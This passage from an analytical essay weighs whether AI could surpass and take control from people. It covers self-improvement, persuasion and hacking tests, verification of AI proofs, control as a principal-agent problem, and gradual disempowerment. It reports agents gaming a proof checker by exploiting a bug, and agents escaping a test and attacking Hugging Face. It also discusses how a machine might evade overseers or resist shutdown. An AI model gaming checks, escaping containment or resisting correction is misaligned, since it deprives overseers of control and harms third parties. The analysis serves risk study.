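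Thorstad says it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false. That seems too strong, since his examples come from fields where the product couldn't do the research. But he is right that showing *r* might rise above 1 for a while isn't enough. *r* would have to stay above 1 all the way from human level to something as far above us as we are above mice.

### Routes past human level

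Self-improvement is one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could also keep scaling up today's methods, invent fundamentally different ones, or organise many human-level systems into companies and markets. They can pursue all four routes at once, and progress on one may help with the others. AI could improve itself by rewriting its own code, but also by producing better training data for the next model or dividing work among specialised copies to free up resources.

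The most familiar obstacle to scaling is that good training text may run short later this decade. Developers may get around this by having models learn from simulations or from their own best answers. That worked for AlphaZero in chess, which has exact rules, but nobody has a comparably exact simulation of a hospital. Scaling also needs money, chips and energy, and local opposition can delay construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

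AI may need new methods even to reach human level. According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that training a large model on human data and then fine-tuning it isn't enough, and many are working on what this approach lacks, such as the ability to keep learning after training. No one can forecast when a new method will appear. Companies might also struggle to tell whether a new system is better. People may not be able to grade work that is beyond them, and an automatic grader may have faults that a clever system can exploit.

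In an experiment described by Genewein and colleagues, researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. If developers had used those results to train the next model, they would have rewarded cheating. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. This suggests that AI may also be able to help with checking.

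Governments or companies could also slow AI down deliberately, perhaps after an accident. Genewein and colleagues think competition between countries might override such a slowdown. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count, but they don't know which obstacles will be serious.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies report large gains from using AI in their own research. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers in a broader METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and progress doesn't necessarily grow in proportion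 to the amount of code.

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to roughly estimate whether AI progress is close to sustaining its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again. Each point would therefore have to increase research by roughly 15%, since seven successive increases of 15% nearly triple it.

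The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% a point. At 15% a point, it would have grown about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger.

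This conclusion is fragile because it depends on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the paper also cites an estimate of ten times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4% a point, which is too low under either estimate. The data don't yet show whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself, though the more cautious productivity estimates suggest it hasn't.

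Even a real acceleration might be brief. If training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Further improvements to that step can then save at most $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the process than others.

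They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Each advance could speed up the next in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while progress barely speeds up in work that is harder to judge. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would make AI's abilities even more uneven, and machines might excel at mathematics well before they could manage a school. But the acceleration might not stay narrow, since a system working on algorithms could discover a way for AI to learn any new job from a few examples.

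### Forecasts of different events

Early forecasts of superhuman machines have a poor record. Chalmers notes that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, though he later dropped the estimate. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Thorstad cites a survey published in 2016 in which the median answer from leading AI researchers was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050.

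Recent forecasts can look contradictory because they are about different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would speed up threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) gave it 8%.

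Both could be right, because Clark's forecast is about whether machines can do the work, while the METR question is about how fast the work goes. An AI might build its successor unaided but take as long as people do, or each improvement might be harder than the last. Neither the forecast nor the question is about whether machines will surpass people at everything, so even if both events happened, Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still be right that humans will remain better in some areas.

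Better data could show who is right about the speed. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much computing power they use to train each model, so that outsiders can work out how quickly the algorithms are improving. If the algorithms improved faster and faster while research staff and computing power stayed level, that would be strong evidence that AI was speeding up its own improvement. A company could also randomly assign some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much real progress they made. That would be far more informative than asking researchers how productive they feel.

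To learn whether machines will pass people across the board, we would have to look at the work that is hardest to check, such as running a business or teaching a class. If AI improved at this work about as fast as it improved at mathematics, a lasting human lead would look unlikely. If it barely improved at this work for several years while getting much better at programming and mathematics, that would support the view that some human strengths will last.

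## How much is an intellectual advantage worth?

Even a machine that surpassed people at nearly everything would gain nothing from its lead in some tasks. A careful ten-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly and never lose, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw every game against that child. In other tasks, greater intelligence keeps improving results for much longer. The takeover argument depends on intelligence giving a large advantage in the tasks that decide who holds power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power, expect that advantage to be small.

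### Where extra ability stops helping

Chess leaves far more room for skill than noughts and crosses. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and a draw counts as half a win. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 400-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.91, and an 800-point lead raises it to 0.99, so the second 400 points add only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the first. Further improvement barely raises the expected score against the same opponent, at least when both sides start with the same pieces.

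In forecasting, chance limits how much a better forecaster can gain. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². No forecaster can reduce the first term. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, someone who says 60% has 0.22, and someone who says 50% has 0.25. Moving from 50% to 60% therefore achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement.

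But a small edge in accuracy can be worth a lot to someone who can act on it repeatedly. Suppose traders think an event has a 60% chance of happening and sell 60p contracts that pay £1 if it does. A buyer who knows that the true chance is 70% expects to make 10p on each contract. If she buys one contract on each of 100 independent events like this, she expects a profit of £10 on an outlay of £60, with only about a 1% chance of losing money overall. Her advantage lasts until other traders notice and the price rises to 70p, so the value of being right depends partly on whether other people can catch up.

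### Limits on any machine

Some limits would apply to any intelligent system. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list six kinds of limit.

| Limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | Information can't travel faster than light, and erasing it takes a minimum amount of energy. |
| Real time | Experiments on living things or economies can't be rushed unless an accurate simulation can replace them. |
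| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and building the others takes time and materials. |
| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise, which limits prediction and control. |
| Complexity | Some problems need more computing than any practical computer could do. |
| Logic | Some mathematical statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms, and no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. |

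Imprecise measurements of today's weather limit even a brilliant forecaster. If small measurement errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

Limits on computing are often less strict in practice. A salesman who has to visit 30 cities and return home has about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes. A computer that checked a billion billion routes a second would need about 140,000 years to try them all, but cleverer methods find excellent routes quickly. Genewein and colleagues accept that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do specific things such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

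We also can't infer much about the gap between people and machines from most of these limits, since both face them and people may be far from reaching them. The limits on experiments and building matter more here, as in Naam's example of an AI that can design a faster chip but can't make it alone.

### Beating people without a rook

A machine that tried to take control would probably start with less money, equipment and authority than the people opposing it. Chess is one way to measure how much skill can make up for having fewer resources, because a strong program can start the game with pieces missing.

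Leela Chess Zero is a chess program far stronger than any human, and its developers run versions designed to play with a handicap. In November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem played these versions in slow games, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela played 31 of the games without one of its rooks, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. Its opponents in those games were mostly strong club players and masters. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on a measure of how accurately they had played.

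Leela does even better in fast games. Again playing without a rook, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly at three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, lost a match by 9.5 to 4.5 despite having an extra rook, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The developers then offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14.

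These results give a rough exchange rate between skill and material. The developers estimate that in slow games, a player rated 2600 would break even with Leela if Leela started without a knight, and a player rated 2400 would break even if it started without a rook. On their scale, where a missing pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a knight counts as about 3 and a rook as about 4. One more unit of material therefore makes up for about 200 rating points. With equal material, a player rated 200 points above an opponent would have an expected score of 0.76. These estimates could easily be off, because they come from the program's own developers and rely on a small number of slow games.

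Time to think also helps the humans. Playing without a rook, Leela performed nearly 600 rating points better in the fast games against top grandmasters than in the slow games in Jerusalem.

Strength at ordinary chess wasn't enough to get these results. Marcogio9 (2024) recalls in *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* that Komodo Dragon, an older program, started without a knight in three matches against grandmasters and won only 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Leela instead exploits human mistakes. The chess site Lichess explains that Leela avoids exchanging pieces, even when doing so objectively worsens its position, because a simpler position would be easier for a human to win. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves.

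This is good evidence that a large advantage in skill can overcome a serious shortage of resources. But chess favours the machine in several ways. Both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and the human can't bring in more pieces or ask for help. The human also can't use a chess program, and a player with an extra rook and even a moderately strong program would probably win nearly every game. By December 2025 Leela's special versions had played more than a million games, whereas a machine would have few chances to practise taking over a country. Even in chess, skill can't overcome every shortage, since a player with only a king can never give checkmate.

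### How humans came to dominate other apes

The gorilla problem uses humans' power over other apes as evidence of what superior intelligence can do. Its strength as a warning about machines depends on whether that power came from better individual brains or from knowledge that people built up over many generations.

The case that individual intelligence matters is that other apes raised among people don't become like people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned many human habits but never learned to talk. Something in the human brain lets a child absorb what the surrounding adults know far better than a chimpanzee can.

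The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mainly to accumulated culture, and that nobody is clever enough to survive in most places without it. One of his examples is the expedition led by Robert Burke and William Wills, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous without careful preparation. The explorers copied only part of the method. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

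Henrich also draws on a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but roughly twice as well on social tasks, which included learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that children start out with a special talent for learning from others, and that much of adults' superior reasoning comes later. But children's brains also keep developing after that age, so the study can't show how much of the later gap comes from culture.

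The two explanations are partly compatible, since a species needs unusual brains to accumulate culture, but they give different reasons to worry about machines. If individual intelligence was decisive, one brilliant machine might be dangerous by itself. If culture was decisive, that machine would be more like Burke, whose cleverness was little help far from home, and the greater danger would come from many machines building on one another's discoveries.

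Even if culture was decisive, that offers little comfort, because machines may be very good at culture too. Genewein and colleagues point out that people have to put what they know into words, which others must then interpret, and that much is lost in the process. AI systems can pool their experience directly, so their culture might eventually develop much faster than ours. But a lot of practical knowledge isn't in the text that language models learn from, and machines would have to get it from experiments or from people willing to teach them.

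### Intelligence among leaders and high earners

If intelligence brings people power, the most powerful people should be exceptionally intelligent. Sweden has unusually good data on this. While military service was compulsory, the army tested the intelligence of nearly all men at about 18, and researchers can compare the scores with what the men did later.

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used data on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83% of the population on cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and higher than 92% on an interview that assessed qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The interview score had nearly twice the weight of cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive. Large-company chief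 executives earned about 12 times as much as other people, but cognitive ability, the interview score and height together explained only about a tenth of their pay premium.

Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers about 50,000 elected Swedish politicians, with test scores for many of the men. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84, or roughly 10 and 13 IQ points. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers. Yet doctors scored higher than both groups. Academic economists and political scientists also had very high cognitive scores but some of the lowest scores for leadership.

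The evidence on the highest earners conflicts. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used data on 59,000 Swedish men and found that cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the study covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

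Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, which found no such plateau. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and almost none of them had very low scores. Terviö's earlier *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, which used Finnish data, found that average ability rose more and more steeply near the top. The Swedish data therefore can't settle whether ability matters less among the richest people. In all these studies, though, people at the top are on average clearly brighter than most, but far from the brightest.

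This doesn't show that intelligence has little effect on success. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and success is 0.3, and the rest of success depends on other things, including luck. The most successful 0.1% of people would then average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in success, but only 0.3 × 3.4, or about 1.0, in intelligence. That is close to what Adams and colleagues found for the heads of large companies. In the same model, someone 10 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would on average be 3 above it in success. About one person in 740 is at least that successful, so this would mean an excellent career but not world domination.

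The model may be useless at that distance, because nobody has ever been 10 standard deviations above average and the relationship may not stay linear. The Swedish test gives the top 4% the same score, so it can't distinguish between people near the top of the human range. Physical strength is a useful comparison, because it barely affects which healthy adults become rich, yet steam engines with the strength of hundreds of people transformed economies. The engines' owners got the money, and an AI might likewise bring power mostly to its owners.

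Many of the cleverest people become doctors or scientists and don't seek power, so their absence from high office is weak evidence that they couldn't get there. A machine would seek power if it had an instrumental reason to do so.

Intelligence may also matter more for groups than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does, because intelligent people cooperate and save more. If this is right, a large group of intelligent machines could gain much more from their intelligence than the studies of individuals suggest. But estimates of national IQ are often unreliable. Rich countries also have better schools and health care, which raise test scores, so some of the correlation is probably due to wealth raising IQ.

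### What AI can already do in persuasion

Direct tests of AI avoid the problem of extrapolating from people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Others chatted about something non-political as a baseline.

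| Human persuaders | Shift compared with baseline | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their own past conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

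Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI still changes people's minds, though not through superhuman wisdom about people.

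In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, more than three times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor complained about the low stakes in an earlier study, which used a £20 charity bonus, and their complaint applies even more strongly to £1. Nobody has shown that AI can persuade people to hand over their savings or betray their employer more often than a skilled con artist can.

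The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and it could talk to millions at once if it could reach them. But its opponents could use AI too, and the experiments didn't test two AIs trying to persuade the same person of opposite things.

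### What AI can already do in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over completely. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company.

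In a long attack, greater ability is worth a lot to both attackers and defenders, because small changes in the reliability of each step greatly change the chance of finishing. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a success rate of about 96% per step. A better model that managed 99% would finish about 72% of the time, but defenders who cut the rate to 90% would reduce the chance of finishing to about 3%.

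AI also helps defenders directly. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. Each flaw would let a program already on a computer gain more control over it. But an attacker with the same ability would need only one unrepaired flaw.

### What the takeover argument needs

A machine could take control without being much better than people at forecasting elections or running a hospital. It would have to get computers and money, hold on to them when people tried to take them back, and gain some power over the physical world. For this to work, the returns to intellect would have to be high in at least some of these areas:

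- hacking against alert defenders who have AI of their own
- persuading or deceiving people who have a lot to lose, while others warn them
- planning a long operation without anyone noticing
- designing and making weapons or robots, if too few people would cooperate

An intellectual advantage brought real gains in the experiments on persuasion and hacking, but under much easier conditions than these. The chess results suggest that good planning can make up for a lack of resources, though only in a game where nothing is hidden. The limits on experiments and building would slow down a machine making weapons or robots, however intelligent it was.

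The machine wouldn't need high returns in all four. If it could persuade enough people to work for it, for example, it might not need robots. But if a plan depends on several abilities, one weak ability can ruin it. Suppose a plan has four independent stages and the machine has a 90% chance of success at each. The plan succeeds about 66% of the time, but only about 7% of the time if the chance at one stage drops to 10%. Someone who believes a takeover is possible needs to find just one plan without such a weak stage, while someone who wants to rule it out has to find a weak stage in every plan, including those that only a more intelligent machine would think of.

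## Can the less capable keep control of the more capable?

A takeover plan can also fail because people notice it and stop it. To stop machines more capable than themselves, people would have to judge work they couldn't have done and correct systems they don't fully understand. People already do something similar when they hire a plumber, since someone who knows nothing about plumbing can tell whether the tap still drips.

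### Checking a proof and finding one

Much of the hope of controlling more capable machines depends on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 can divide by each prime number in turn, and will succeed at the 24th attempt, with 89. If a friend suggests 89 × 97, a single multiplication confirms it. In the same way, people might be able to check a machine's answers even when they could never have found them.

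This idea was tested at scale in mathematics on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the work after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 families and solutions to special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

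About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The checker only applies fixed rules of logic, so it can be far simpler than whatever wrote the proof. This is probably the best example so far of a less capable system reliably checking a more capable one.

The guarantee covers only the statement written in Lean, and someone has to translate the original problem into Lean. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. If the translator typed "every positive even number below 2" by mistake, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because there are no such numbers, and the conjecture itself would remain unproved. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

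More than half of the results had no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error in one also ruined a construction in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

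Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one when the same person or machine does both. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But checking can take longer than finding when a fast machine produces the solutions and people check them. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.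 If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 16 years.

OpenAI's releases suggest that checking results is falling behind producing them. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean proofs for all ten results. Two months later it published 372 results and had Lean proofs for fewer than half. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

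Even a small error rate in checking matters when most of the answers are wrong. Suppose a machine offers proofs for 4,000 problems and only 400 are correct. A checker that accepts every correct proof and 2% of the faulty ones will accept 472, of which 72, or about 15%, are wrong. The share could be much higher if the machine has learned what gets past the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned this when it found a bug in the proof software.

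Much important work has no equivalent of Lean. If an AI proposes a reform of a country's schools, people can check its arithmetic and its sources, but they may wait ten years to see the results. Even then they won't know what would have happened without the reform. In the meantime they have to judge the proposal partly by how convincing it sounds. In the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims convinced people about as well as accurate ones.

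### Directing experts who know more

People also rely on experts whose work they can't check. A patient usually can't tell whether an operation was necessary, and a company's owner may understand the business less well than its manager does. Economists call the person who wants the work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes controlling a superintelligence as a principal-agent problem, with humanity as the principal.

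A selfish agent has a reason to stay honest as long as

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is what the agent would then lose and *G* is what it would gain by cheating. Suppose a surgeon could earn £5,000 from an unnecessary operation, with a 2% chance of discovery and a career worth £1 million to lose. The expected loss is £20,000, so even a surgeon with no conscience would refuse. If the operation were so complicated that the chance of discovery fell to 0.1%, the expected loss would be only £1,000, and cheating would pay.

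A machine far more capable than its overseers would reduce *p* in the same way, because they would understand less of what it did. *L* might be small too:

- **Law.** A court can jail a surgeon but not a program. It can fine the company that runs the program, which gives the company a reason to control it but doesn't give the program a reason to behave.
- **Reputation.** A surgeon has a career to protect, while developers replace their models every few months.
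- **Dependence.** A surgeon needs other people for almost everything. AI still needs people to make chips and run power stations, but that restraint would weaken if machines took over those jobs.

People could threaten to switch the machine off or retrain it. The threat would deter the machine only if being switched off or retrained would hinder its goal, but then the machine would also have a reason to stop people from doing either.

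Second opinions may also help less, since copies of one AI model can share the same blind spots and might share an interest in hiding a problem.

People have also lost control of their human agents when those agents held most of the force. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered Pertinax, the Roman emperor it was supposed to protect, and sold his throne to the highest bidder. The guards knew that no court in Rome could punish them.

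Developers have some advantages that no employer has. They choose how to train a model, can test thousands of copies before relying on one, and can repeat the same situation with small changes to see what affects its behaviour. These advantages could make up for much of the restraint that law and reputation place on employees but not on models, unless the model can tell a test from real use.

### No general test for harmful programs

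Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether running it would be dangerous. Deterrence would matter less if such a procedure existed.

The proof starts with a hypothetical perfect checker, which takes any program and its input, always finishes, and always says correctly whether running the program would harm people. It then uses a program with two steps. The first step runs another program, T, which can't harm anyone by itself. The second step does something harmful, but only runs if T finishes. The combined program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any given program would finish. But this is the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, so the checker can't exist.

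For example, T could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. The combined program would be harmful only if Goldbach's conjecture were false. A perfect harm checker would therefore settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove since 1742.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on intelligence and applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs safely in practice without a formal guarantee, but they doubt that this would hold for a superintelligence that keeps adapting. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though also pessimistic about containing powerful AI, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

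It also rules out only a checker that is right every time. A more cautious checker could block every program it couldn't prove harmless. It would let nothing harmful through, but it would also block many harmless programs and perhaps most of the useful ones.

One of the paper's examples, the busy beaver problem, shows how much people can do without a general method. The problem is a puzzle about tiny abstract computers that either eventually stop or run forever. In 2016, about 40 of these computers with five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved it for all of them and had a computer check the proof.

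This supports the reply by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can test every possible AI, but point out that developers don't have to run them all. Developers could start with a few components that provably behave as required and combine them only in ways that preserve this behaviour, so that every system they built would be provably safe in the same sense.

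An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes one such design. A model that always finishes its calculation passes each output to a judge, a program that approves or rejects it. If the judge rejects it, the system gives a harmless standard answer instead. The system can therefore never produce an output that the judge would reject.

Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. A judge can easily confirm that a number lies between 0 and 1, but deciding whether a plan for a new factory will harm anyone requires extensive knowledge of the world. Checking every input in advance is also impractical, since there are about 10⁹⁶ possible 40-character messages at eight bits per character. An agent that runs a model repeatedly may no longer be guaranteed to finish, so Melo and colleagues want a hard limit on how long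 it can run.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected to this kind of solution. They argued that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. The dispute is therefore about how much usefulness people would have to give up to get a guarantee. Nobody has measured that for systems as capable as today's, let alone for a superintelligence.

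A guarantee of safety could also stop holding once the system changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He argues that using another AI to check doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would need auditing too. But his argument, made in a single-author preprint, again concerns every possible system, so developers could still refuse any change that lacks a new proof of safety. That would slow the system's improvement, and a competitor might not do the same.

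### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a large group of AI agents that didn't surpass people at everything. It was testing their hacking ability in a closed environment when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as ETV Bharat also reports. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

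In August, METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

People can therefore lose control for a time when agents have an advantage in one dangerous skill, are numerous, and are inadequately monitored. Numbers matter because misbehaviour that is rare for any one agent becomes likely to occur somewhere in a large group. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in a thousand chance of starting something forbidden, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would. An agent that starts may also draw in others if they can communicate.

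The incident gives some support to instrumental convergence, because the agents seem to have attacked a company as a means to another goal. The support would be stronger if the agents had been doing ordinary office work, but OpenAI was testing hacking. About 500 agents didn't join in, so systems built and tested by one company don't always act together.

OpenAI regained control, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents planned to keep power or could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and a more capable group of agents could do a lot in that time.

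### Losing control without a takeover

People could also give control away. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even without a sudden attack or a power-seeking AI. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. If machines did the work, that second reason would disappear.

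The machines could replace people by being cheaper, even if they made worse decisions. Suppose a loan officer decides 92% of applications correctly and costs a bank £40 for each one, while an AI gets 90% right and costs 4p. If each mistake costs £500, the average cost per application, including mistakes, is £80 for the officer and about £50 for the AI. The bank will choose the AI. A rival that kept its loan officers for the sake of human judgment would have to charge more or earn less.

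Kulveit and colleagues think competition of this kind would spread from routine tasks to decisions about investment and hiring. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If wages shrank towards nothing, most people would lose their main source of money, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people wanted.

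People might still live comfortably on benefits or investments while machines made most economic decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

Governments might not prevent this. A state that taxes its citizens' wages needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

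Oil is a partial comparison. Some governments that get most of their money from oil give their citizens little say, but Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil. It already had strong democratic institutions, which suggests that countries should settle how to share power and income before AI replaces much human work. Pensioners are another partial exception, since they keep a lot of political influence after they stop working. But they live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and no country has yet had to manage without workers.

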